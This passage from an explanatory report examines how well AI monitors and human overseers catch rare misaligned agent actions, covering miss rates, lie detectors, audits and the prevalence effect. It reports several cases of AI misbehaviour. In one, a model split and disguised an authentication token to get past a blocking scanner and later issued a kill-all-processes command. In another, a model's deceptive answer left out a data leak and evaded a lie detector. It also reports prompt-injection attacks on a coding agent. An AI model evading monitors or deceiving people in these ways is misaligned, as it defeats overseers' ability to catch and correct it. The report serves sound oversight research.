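Nobody has published the true base rate, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it determined that the roughly 40 blocked actions among the 10,000 were acceptable. If it counted every block in ordinary traffic as a false alarm, some of the 40 may have been correct blocks. In that case, the base rate can't have been much above 1 in 200, or the overseer would have blocked more than 40 actions.

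The harm done by low precision depends on what happens after an alert. In auto mode, when the overseer blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to continue, so a false alarm causes one retry. Auto mode prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A precision of 2% may be tolerable there, but a security team that had to investigate every alert would work through 48 false ones for each real one.

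The number of alerts is weak evidence of precision. In its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, and takes this as evidence that the overseer is doing useful work. False alarms alone could produce that figure. If a typical session sends 26 actions to the overseer and each has an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, 10% of sessions will contain at least one.

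### Two stages of review

Claude Code's AI overseer decides in two stages. The first gives an immediate yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. The second examines only the actions the first flagged. It gets the same information but reasons before deciding.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Likelihood ratio | 11 | 208 |
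| Precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 17% |

The second stage removes 95% of the false alarms and 11% of the hits. In a million actions with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it prevents about 81,000 false alarms and adds 104 misses. It is worth using unless a miss is more than about 780 times as harmful as a false alarm. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that threshold rises to about 7,800 times.

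A stricter threshold in the first stage would also have reduced false alarms, but it would have missed more cases than the two stages together. Under the equal-spread model, the first stage has a d′ of 2.9. Lowering its false-alarm rate to 0.4% with a stricter threshold would have reduced the hit rate to about 59%. The two stages together reach 83% at that false-alarm rate, equivalent to a d′ of 3.6, so the extra reasoning seems to have improved discriminability as well as moving the threshold. These d′ values are rough because the hit rates come from 52 cases, from a different source than the 10,000 ordinary actions.

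### How many alerts people can review

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents sends suspicious sessions to people, so false alarms take up staff time. As described earlier, it produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of sessions over five months. That is about seven alerts a day, and at most one for every 20,000 sessions. A false-alarm rate of 0.4% per session would have produced 80,000 false alerts from 20 million sessions, or more than 500 a day.

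A small number of alerts makes review practical, but it doesn't reveal how many failures a monitor missed. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, and the monitor may miss the same subtle failures that they do. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure the miss rate on open-ended real traffic.

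The monitor also had no access to some of the traffic (less than 0.1%), mostly from unusual or local setups. If those sessions resembled the rest, they would have produced about one more moderate alert. The gap matters more if agents misbehave more often in unusual setups, or if a misaligned agent can move its work into one.

### When the traffic changes

The false-alarm rate itself can rise when an AI overseer encounters data unlike its training data. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, studied this problem by testing SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), a method that aims to reserve expert reviewers for the answers most likely to be lies.

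The detector is a logistic regression that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether an answer is deceptive. When reviewers compare answers to produce training data, the detector sends the answers it flags to a reliable but expensive reviewer and the rest to a cheap one. The researchers simulated both reviewers. The cheap one preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, while the expensive one preferred a flagged lie 12% of the time.

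The researchers trained some detectors on the task dataset and others on either MASK (the honesty benchmark) or a small collection of simple true and false statements. They compared the detectors at thresholds where each caught 90% of the lies in the task data. The false-alarm rates in the table come from Hollinsworth and colleagues. The last column shows what those rates would mean for a reviewer if one answer in 1,000 were a lie.

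| Model | Detector's training data | False-alarm rate | Flags to review per lie caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | same dataset | 0.3% | 4 |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7% | 42 |
| Llama | simple statements | 14% | 156 |
| Qwen | same dataset | 1.9% | 22 |
| Qwen | MASK | 43–67% | 480–740 |

At the worst of these rates, reviewers would read two-thirds of all honest answers, and the detector would save them very little work. Setting the threshold to catch 90% of lies also requires labeled lies from the new data. A company without them would have to keep its old threshold and might catch fewer lies without knowing it.

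Detectors can also fail when the answers come from a new source. In another test, the questions stayed the same, but researchers trained the detector on answers written in advance, mostly by other models, and then applied it to the answers of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. When it was set to catch a large share of the untruthful answers, it also flagged more than half of the truthful ones. Training the detector on the model's own answers largely solved the problem.

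Collecting that training data is expensive when lies are rare. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), which introduced SOLiD, notes that most of the expensive labels are then used to search for examples of deception. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, an expert who checks answers at random reads an average of 1,000 to find one lie.

A cheaper variant, SOLiD-Defer, rejects every flagged answer without expert review, and models trained with it were about as honest as those trained with the full method. Throwing away some honest answers does little harm when collecting training data, but a company can't discard alerts about live sessions in the same way.

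SOLiD worked better on larger models. With a detector that caught 99% of lies in the training data, undetected lies made up 34% of the smallest Llama model's answers after training and 14% of the largest one's. Even 14% is far more than the 99% hit rate might suggest, partly because training can make undetected lies more common when the cheap reviewer rewards them.

One of the surviving lies shows how well they can be hidden. The model was advising an activist about a protest and knew that the company she was protesting against had obtained her personal data. When asked how preparations were going, it mentioned police patrols and counterprotesters but not the data leak. The detector scored this answer 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1, lower than the 0.0043 it gave an answer that disclosed the leak.

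### How far to trust a measured miss rate

The 17% miss rate for Claude Code's overseer comes from nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. The interval contains every true miss rate for which nine misses would be within about two standard deviations of the expected number. If the true rate were 9.4%, the expected number would be 4.9 with a standard deviation of 2.1, so nine would be just under two standard deviations too many. If the true rate were 29.7%, the expected number would be 15.4 with a standard deviation of 3.3, so nine would be just under two standard deviations too few.

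This uncertainty hardly affects precision. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would be 18% at one end of the interval and 15% at the other, but the number of misses per million actions would range from 94 to about 300. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus five percentage points would take about 220 misaligned cases, and narrowing it to plus or minus three points would take about 600.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, and the choice of cases can affect the estimate much more. Anthropic drew the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so actions that nobody noticed are missing. This is a form of verification bias. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send sensitive data elsewhere, the same overseer missed 5.7%, with an interval of 4.4% to 7.3%. This estimate is more precise, but the synthetic attempts are less like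 the agent's real mistakes.

Later tests add to the spread of estimates. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. The overseer missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

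BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test with a much worse result. The testers wrote 128 scenarios that varied features such as the number of objects a command could affect and the risk to shared systems. An AI judge, with human checks, labeled the 253 resulting actions. Auto mode failed to block 115 of the 142 misaligned actions (81%). The published rates imply that 51 of those misses never reached the overseer, because auto mode lets some kinds of action through without review, such as edits to files inside the project. The overseer missed 64 of the 91 misaligned actions it examined (70%).

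An estimate of zero misses needs an interval too. If an overseer's true miss rate is m, its chance of catching all n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still plausible:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, an overseer who catches all n seeded cases could still miss up to about 3/n of such cases, at 95% confidence. For 300 cases, that limit is 1%. If the overseer misses one of the 300, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6%. Tarre reports that OpenAI's monitor performed perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code. If that test had 50 attempts, the true miss rate on such attempts could still be as high as about 6%.

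The rule requires independent cases. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, tried 72 attacks on Claude Code in auto mode ten times each, hiding hostile instructions in material that the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. If the attempts were independent, the rule would put the attack success rate at no more than 0.4%. If repeating an attack always gave the same result, there were only 72 independent tests, and the limit would be 4%.

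In this case, the zero is also little evidence of how well the overseer catches attacks. Without auto mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, equivalent to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The agent already resisted nearly all the attacks, so there were almost none left for the overseer to catch.

### Auditing the cases that nobody flagged

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic among its ways of evaluating monitors, alongside red-teaming and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

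The simplest audit is to review a random sample of the actions the overseer passed. Suppose one passed action in 100,000 is misaligned, as would happen if about one action in 17,000 were misaligned and the overseer missed 17% of those. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to read 300,000 passed actions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. At a minute each, that takes 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. To estimate the number of misses to within 50%, reviewers would need to find about 15, which would mean reading about 1.5 million passed actions.

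Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly condemn one acceptable action in 1,000, an audit of 300,000 actions will produce about 300 false misses and three real ones. Every apparent miss therefore needs a second, more careful investigation, which is practical for about 300 actions. A company could also have a more capable AI do the first reading, but the audit would then leave out any failure that neither AI system recognizes.

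Reviewers can find more misses for the same effort if they concentrate on suspicious cases. In stratified sampling, they divide the passed cases into groups by suspicion score and review a random sample from each group, sampling a larger share of the more suspicious groups. To estimate the total misses in each group, they multiply the misses found by the group's size divided by its sample size. The next table shows an invented example with 10 million passed actions, 100 of them misaligned, and 30,000 reviews.

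| Suspicion score | Passed actions | True misses | Actions reviewed | Expected finds | Weight of each find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, but below the threshold | 20,000 | 80 | 10,000 | 40 | 2 |
| Middle | 980,000 | 15 | 10,000 | 0.15 | 98 |
| Low | 9,000,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.006 | 900 |

A simple random sample of 30,000 would contain no misses 74% of the time. If it contained one, the estimate would be 333 misses. The stratified sample would usually contain about 40 misses, all in the top group, and give an estimate of 80. If the overseer also made 400 confirmed hits in this traffic, the estimated miss rate would be 80 out of 480, or 17%, compared with a true rate of 100 out of 500, or 20%.

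Because every group contributes a random sample, the estimate is right on average even if the suspicion scores are poor, but its precision depends on how well the scores rank the missed cases. If reviewers find no failures in 10,000 low-scoring actions, there could still be up to 2,700 among the 9 million. A company can therefore count its near misses well, but it can't rule out failures that looked entirely innocent, such as the lie that scored 0.0009. Reviewers who skip the low-scoring group to save time are assuming that it contains no failures.

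The weights also require a known chance of selection for each case. LASER, a method from OpenAI, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out conversations that are especially useful for evaluating safety. Such a search can find failures very efficiently, but failures make up a much larger share of its results than of ordinary traffic. Correcting for this requires knowing how likely the method was to select each conversation.

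### Seeding live traffic and replaying incidents

A company that seeds failures doesn't have to search for rare misses, because it creates the failures itself. Suppose it plants 200 dangerous-looking commands in live traffic over several months and uses software to stop them from running. If its overseers catch 160, their estimated miss rate is 20%, with an interval of 15% to 26%. If they also catch 40 real misaligned commands in the same period, the company can estimate that there were 40 / 0.8 = 50 in total and that 10 got through.

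This calculation assumes that the seeded commands are as hard to catch as the real ones. If the overseers catch only half of the real ones, they missed 40 instead of 10. Comparing suspicion ratings can partly test this assumption. If overseers rate the seeded commands as much more suspicious than the real ones they caught, the seeded commands are clearly too easy. Equal ratings are weaker evidence that the difficulty matches, because the real commands that overseers catch are probably easier to catch than those they miss. Seeding also raises the base rate of failures that human overseers see, which may improve their hit rate.

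Replaying known incidents provides realistic cases without waiting for new ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work unsupervised for long periods. In one task, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that graded them. When a scanner spotted an authentication token and blocked the attempt, the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while its program was running. After incidents like this one, OpenAI paused internal access and built a monitor that follows the whole session.

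To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran the model in a small set of environments where it had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low severity. In one miss, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out without running, which may be why OpenAI considered it minor. Researchers studying the monitor should grade the action by what the command would have done if it had run, since the monitor had no part in stopping it.

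OpenAI notes that when an incident is rerun, the model doesn't necessarily repeat the misaligned action, because its behavior is partly random and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. Researchers therefore have to label each rerun afresh, and a session without an alert may be one in which the model behaved well. Giving the new monitor the original transcript avoids this problem, because the transcript contains the misaligned action. But researchers then can't see what the agent would have done after the monitor stepped in. An agent that had already worked around one scanner might well have tried to work around the monitor too.

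Both kinds of replay assume that future failures will resemble past ones that somebody noticed. OpenAI's earlier tests had not captured the failures that led it to pause the model. An incident also becomes a poor test of a monitor once a company has used it to improve that monitor. Apollo Research therefore retested Claude Code's overseer on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved overseer caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

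## Why people miss more when failures are rare

People's hit rates and false-alarm rates usually change when the base rate changes, but the calculations of precision assumed that they stay the same. In studies of visual search, where people look for a target among other objects, psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They call this the prevalence effect.

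### The same targets at two base rates

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner ran the founding experiment in 2005. They asked untrained volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled luggage X-rays, with cluttered, overlapping objects. The volunteers could look at each picture for as long as they liked. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When 1% of the pictures did, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). False alarms were less common at the lower rate, which Wolfe's later review gives as 2% instead of 1%. According to the review, such experiments use students instead of radiologists because testing the low rate took 2,000 trials, and no radiologist has time to read thousands of extra scans.

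Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists during their daily work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, all under invented names, to a hospital's normal screening. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognizing a planted case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 mammograms in a session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published rates.

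| | Clinic (base rate about 1%) | Laboratory (base rate 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 30% | 12% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader, so the cancers were visible. The rise in misses was statistically significant, but the fall in false alarms was not. The difference in d′ could also be due to chance, since its standard error is about 0.3.

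The two settings differed in more than the base rate. In the laboratory, recalling a healthy woman had no consequences, which alone gave radiologists a reason to flag more cases. In the clinic, only the radiologist who happened to get a planted case read it. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and that the errors changed in the same directions as in other prevalence experiments. A cleaner test is hardly possible, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer.

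Detection depends on how rare each kind of target is, as well as on the overall base rate. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Unfamiliarity may explain part of the gap, since players had seldom seen the rarest items. Overseers of AI face the same difficulty. Even if one session in 100 contained some unauthorized action, a particular kind, such as disguising a stolen password, might appear in only one in 100,000.

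### Why people miss rare targets

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right. Each predicts a different pattern in the data.

| Explanation | False alarms when targets are rare | Time taken to answer "no" | Most telling evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | fewer | little change | people look straight at the target and reject it |
| Giving up sooner | fewer or unchanged | shorter | people never look at the target |
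| Habitual "no" | fewer or unchanged | shorter | people correct the miss if they can |
| Declining vigilance | unchanged or more | longer or more erratic | misses increase during a session although the base rate stays the same |

As the formula for the best threshold showed, it makes sense to use a stricter threshold when targets are rare. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes this as a change in where a decision starts. People gather evidence about an item until they have enough to call it either a target or harmless. When targets are rare, they start closer to "harmless," so they need more evidence to reach "target." The shift reverses when targets are very common. Wolfe's volunteers then made more false alarms and missed fewer targets. People don't necessarily shift as far as they should according to the formula. If the costs of errors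 had stayed the same, an ideal observer as skilled as the radiologists would have raised c by about 3 between the laboratory and the clinic, but the radiologists raised it by 0.44.

People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017), 141 students looked for a T among 24 similar shapes. They found 58% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 40% when a tenth did. They took 6.5 seconds on average to answer "no" when targets were common and 4.9 seconds when they were rare. Their "yes" answers took 3.7 seconds in both conditions.

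The values of c and d′ alone don't show whether the students raised their threshold for reporting a T or gave up searching too early. Their false-alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.4%, so d′ stayed at about 2.3 or 2.4 while c rose from 0.9 to 1.5. A higher threshold alone could explain this, but giving up early can also lower both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, because someone who examines fewer shapes has fewer chances to find a T or to mistake another shape for one.

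Eye tracking separates the two explanations better. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes a classic study of radiologists looking for lung nodules. In about 30% of the errors, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In another 25%, the radiologist looked at it for less than 0.6 seconds, which the researchers took as a failure to recognize it. In the remaining 45%, the radiologist looked for longer and still decided wrongly. Studies that vary the base rate find that when targets are rare, people more often never look at them and more often reject them after looking. The balance between these failures may depend on the task. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* reports that early quitting isn't the cause when the display keeps moving.

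According to the habit explanation, people see the target but press "no" before they can stop themselves because they have pressed it so often. Fleck and Mitroff tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) by giving half of their 20 participants a key that reversed the previous answer.

| Share of displays with a target | Misses without the key | Misses with the key, before corrections | Misses with the key, after corrections |
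|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The participants used the key almost entirely to correct misses, even though nobody told them when they were wrong, which suggests that they had noticed many of the targets. However, Peltier and Becker list two later experiments in which the prevalence effect persisted even though people could correct themselves, and Mitroff's study of the phone game also found a strong effect, so habit is unlikely to be the general explanation. It probably matters most when targets are easy to recognize and answers are fast. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per display, whereas a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray.

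Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention over time. Laboratory tests of vigilance usually involve brief signals, so a lapse of a second or two can cause a miss. In a search, the image stays on the screen, so a person whose attention drifts can return to it. Rare targets could still weaken attention by making the search boring. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else.

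People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. The best statistical model of these misses used only mind wandering, though it was only slightly better than models that also included the base rate. Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind wandering explains much, but not all, of the prevalence effect.

Even that may be too strong, because in their data mind wandering went with more false alarms and slower "no" answers, while low base rates bring fewer false alarms and faster "no" answers. The low base rate also clearly increased reports of mind wandering only for displays that contained a target. Participants couldn't know in advance which displays those were, so their minds should have wandered equally often during both kinds. Perhaps finding a target made people more likely to say that they had been concentrating. If so, some of the link between wandering and missing arises because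 missing a target made people more likely to report that their minds had wandered.

### How feedback changes the threshold

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a low base rate of 1% to 30%, usually between 2% and 5%, with a medium one of 40% to 60%. The researchers calculated how much c and d′ differed between the two base rates, in standard deviations between people.

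| Effect of a low base rate | Average | 95% confidence interval | Range expected in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold (higher c) | 1.80 | 1.46 to 2.14 | 0.10 to 3.50 |
| Lower d′ | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

A shift of 1.80 means that a typical person searching for rare targets has a stricter threshold than about 96% of people searching for common ones. The average change in d′ is small and could be zero, although individual studies may find sizable changes in either direction.

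The shift was larger by 0.97 (95% interval 0.08 to 1.86) in studies where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms a correct "no," which teaches people to expect nothing. Feedback after a whole block of trials made no detectable difference, but all six estimates of its effect came from one publication. The shift also grew with the gap between the base rates, by about 0.54 for every ten percentage points. Time limits, professional experience and the kind of image had no reliable effect, though too few studies used simple shapes to judge those.

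The true average shift is probably smaller than 1.80. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which often happens when researchers don't publish weak results. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between experiments are a more likely cause, and they point out that unpublished studies could hardly cancel so large an effect. However, they had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

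The evidence on feedback is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. The interval nearly reaches zero, and studies with and without feedback may differ in other ways. Experiments that directly varied feedback do support the finding. In one described by Caruso and colleagues, experts and novices looked for cancerous blood cells. Both groups became stricter at a low base rate when they received feedback, and neither shifted significantly without it. A study of road hazards had a similar result. But two studies that gave no feedback, one by Fleck and Mitroff and one by Dewis and colleagues, still found more misses at low base rates. Feedback seems to strengthen the effect without being necessary for it.

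A developer who approves an agent's commands isn't told whether each decision was correct, but does see what happens next. Usually nothing bad happens, sometimes even after a harmful approval, so the developer may take a quiet session as confirmation that every approval was right. In that case, experiments with feedback would be a better guide to the size of the shift than these results, which might suggest a small one.

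### When rarity widens the category

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. When clear examples of a category become rare, people start putting borderline items into it, which is called prevalence-induced concept change. Caruso and colleagues trace the idea to a 2018 study by Levari and others, which found the effect when people sorted items that varied gradually from one category to another. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that the prevalence effect typically lowers both hits and false alarms. Concept change should raise both, because it lowers the threshold for putting an item in the category.

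Feedback and the type of task largely determine which effect appears.

| Task | With feedback on each answer | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting items that vary gradually | stricter threshold | looser threshold |
| Searching an image for a target | stricter threshold, larger shift | smaller shift towards strictness, or none |

One explanation is that people who keep answering "no" without learning whether they are right begin to doubt their own idea of the target, and so count more things as targets. The boundary between the two rows is not sharp. In a large online study where people judged skin lesions one at a time, they became stricter about what counted as a target when targets were rare and they received feedback, but only slightly looser when they received none.

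Overseers of AI do both kinds of task. Finding the one command in a long log that deletes a shared database is like searching for a definite target, so the overseer's threshold for flagging is likely to become stricter. Deciding whether an agent went too far beyond its instructions, or whether an answer is manipulative, is a matter of degree. An overseer who rarely sees a flagrant case may begin to flag mild ones. A team might then report a steady rate of misaligned behavior even though the agent's conduct was improving.

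The people who label cases for a study could drift in the same way, since they often read long runs of acceptable transcripts without feedback. If their standard for calling a case misaligned loosens, they will label some acceptable cases as misaligned. This error distorts a measured hit rate most when failures are rare. Researchers can check for drift by giving labelers some of the same transcripts at the start and end of the work.

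### Studies that found little or no effect

The best-known evidence against a prevalence effect in radiology is a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues, which found that changing the base rate did not change radiologists' AUC. This is good evidence that discriminability was stable, but not that the miss rate was, because AUC covers all thresholds and would stay the same if radiologists had only become stricter about calling a case abnormal. Fleck and Mitroff took the result as a sign that the effect might not apply to radiologists, who work much more slowly than volunteers in search experiments. But Evans and colleagues report that when Gur's team reanalyzed the data in 2008, the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with the base rate in a way that fits a shift in threshold.

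Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues measured misses in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013). Ten radiologists and ten novices each judged 2,000 lung scans, seeing each for at most one second. A scan could contain one of three kinds of lesion.

| Lesion | Share of scans | Misses by radiologists | Misses by novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulla (usually harmless) | 40% | 4.3% | 6.7% |
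| Ground-glass nodule (sometimes early cancer) | 8% | 1.7% | 8.7% |
| Cancer | 2% | 1.5% | 11.5% |

The radiologists missed the rare lesions less often than the common one. The novices appeared to miss rarer lesions more often, but the difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that knowing which lesions are serious protected the radiologists. This is plausible because radiologists often don't mention a single bulla even when they see it.

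However, the study tested a milder kind of rarity than screening involves. Half of the scans contained some lesion, so participants had no reason to expect a clear scan and no chance to get used to answering "no." The lesions were also easy to see. The radiologists' d′ was about 4.5, a separation so large that even a big change in threshold causes few misses. Overseers might likewise catch a rare but unmistakable command to wipe a database and still miss subtle failures.

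Differences between people are often larger than the prevalence effect. Peltier and Becker describe an earlier experiment with 40 people in which eight found every rare target and three found none. In their own study, students' scores at a 50% base rate correlated at 0.67 with their scores at 10%. Each score included only 27 targets, and correcting for the resulting noise would raise the correlation to roughly 0.8. People who performed well at the high base rate also made fewer false alarms at the low one, so they were more skilled, not just readier to say "yes." Tests of memory, attention and personality added little to the prediction.

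### From images to text and commands

Almost all of this evidence comes from images, but an overseer of AI mainly reads. Kunar and colleagues list letters, driving hazards, moving displays, luggage, mammograms and skin lesions among the materials that have produced the effect.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018) ran the test closest to command approval in *Hacking The Human*. Participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Cyberattacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails. Attacks at the 1% rate were significantly more likely to succeed, and accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer, much as it did in the phone game. As in command approval, people had their own work to do, the attacks were in ordinary-looking text, and a wrong response let them through.

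At the lowest attack rate, 1%, each participant received only three attacks among 300 emails, which gives a rough measure of that person's detection rate. A successful attack also doesn't show whether the person failed to read the email closely, read it and found it acceptable, or responded out of habit. Phishing emails also differ from an agent's dangerous commands because they come from strangers rather than from a tool the developer has chosen to trust.

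Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox." As automatic filters remove more attacks, the remaining ones become rarer, and people become worse at catching them. The same could happen when an AI overseer screens an agent's commands before a person sees the rest, or when a new model misbehaves less often than its predecessor. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of misaligned commands, which raises the person's miss rate from 30% to 45%. The number of misaligned commands that get through still falls by 85%, from 30 in every 100 to 4.5, but anyone who assumed the miss rate would stay at 30% would expect 3.

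Some of these mechanisms should apply to text more readily than others. The shift in threshold depends on what people expect and isn't limited to vision. Caruso and colleagues cite early vigilance experiments with both sounds and images, in which signal frequency changed only the threshold. People seem likely to answer approval prompts out of habit, because the prompts are short, frequent and almost always harmless. Habitual answers seem less likely when someone spends several minutes on a transcript. The greater risk then is that they stop reading too early, because a long log has many places to stop. A study can detect this by recording how far each overseer scrolled. An overseer who never opened the relevant part of the log made the equivalent of a search error, while one who read it and still approved the session made a wrong decision. Researchers have also begun to measure how attention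 declines over long coding sessions.

The size of the effect in AI oversight is uncertain. Few search experiments have used base rates below 1%, and serious misaligned actions may be much rarer. The logarithmic pattern suggests that misses keep increasing as targets become rarer, but extending it from one in 100 to one in 100,000 would be a guess.

### What an enriched study can predict

Because of the prevalence effect, an enriched study, where perhaps half of the cases are misaligned, will usually overestimate the hit rate in everyday work. Suppose the overseer of the 1,000 invented commands, whose d′ was 2.05, has a c of zero in an enriched study. The next table shows what happens if c then rises in daily use while d′ stays the same.

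| c | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (enriched study) | 15% | 15% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 6.4% | 1.1% |
| 1.0 | 49% | 2.1% | 2.3% |

A rise of 0.5, close to what Evans and colleagues found in radiologists and Peltier and Becker found in students, doubles the miss rate. It also lowers the false-alarm rate, so the enriched study overstates how many failures the overseer will catch but understates how reliable each flag will be. A company that planned its staffing around a 15% false-alarm rate would hire too many people to investigate flags and miss twice as many failures as it expected.

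Discriminability carries over from enriched studies more safely than miss rates do. The average d′ in the meta-analysis hardly changed with the base rate, and the AUC of Gur's radiologists stayed the same. The students' correlation suggests that the ranking of overseers also carries over reasonably well. A company could therefore be more confident using an enriched study to choose the better of two reviewers, or of two review screens, than using it to predict either one's miss rate.

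If the study also produced an ROC curve, the company can use it to estimate the hit rate in ordinary traffic. When misaligned cases are very rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so the share of cases that overseers flag in daily work almost equals their false-alarm rate. The company can then read the corresponding hit rate off the curve. If the overseer in the table flagged 2% of commands in daily work, the estimated hit rate would be about 50%, whatever the hit rate in the enriched study. This method works only if the study's acceptable cases are as confusing as those in real traffic and there is enough data at the left edge of the curve, where false-alarm rates are low.

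The estimate is still likely to be optimistic. It assumes that only the threshold differs, but overseers in a short study probably read more of each transcript and get distracted less than they would at work. Evans and colleagues' results allow a rough check. With the laboratory d′ of 1.8 and the clinic's false-alarm rate of 20%, the method predicts that radiologists in the clinic would miss 17% of the cancers, but they missed 30%. Chance could account for much of that gap because there were only 50 cancers. Even so, a company would be wise to treat the predicted hit rate as an upper limit until it has tested its overseers with seeded cases at a realistic base rate.

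## Ways to reduce misses when failures are rare

When failures are rare, overseers require more evidence before they flag an action. Making them more suspicious again reduces misses but increases false alarms. Suppose a company persuades the overseer with a d′ of 2.05 to lower c from 1.0 to 0.5. In a million actions, 1,000 of them misaligned, the overseer catches about 190 more failures but also raises more than 40,000 additional false alarms, over 200 for each extra hit. Improving discriminability can reduce misses with fewer additional false alarms.

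| Remedy | Misses | False alarms | What seems to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | fewer, unless most people miss the target | usually fewer | discriminability, if errors are independent |
| Second reader | fewer | slightly more | threshold, discriminability or both |
| Feedback with many targets | fewer | more | threshold |
| Averaged probability ratings, recalibrated | far fewer | slightly more | discriminability (averaging) and threshold (recalibration) |
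| Planted targets | fewer | from no change to almost three times as many | threshold, and where people look |
| Larger rewards for rare targets | somewhat fewer | not analyzed | probably threshold |
| False reports of poor performance | fewer | more | threshold |
| Forced delay | no change | no change | neither |
| Fewer escalations | fewer, in a simulation | fewer harmless cases to review | the reviewer's fatigue |

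The people in these experiments searched for letters, household objects, weapons, tumors or cancerous blood cells. None of them oversaw an AI, and the one study about AI agents used a simulated reviewer.

### When a majority vote makes misses worse

A company might have several overseers judge each case and accept the majority's judgment. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, show how this can fail. They reanalyzed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and harmless cells. The students knew what share of each block of images were blasts, and when the share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the blasts on average.

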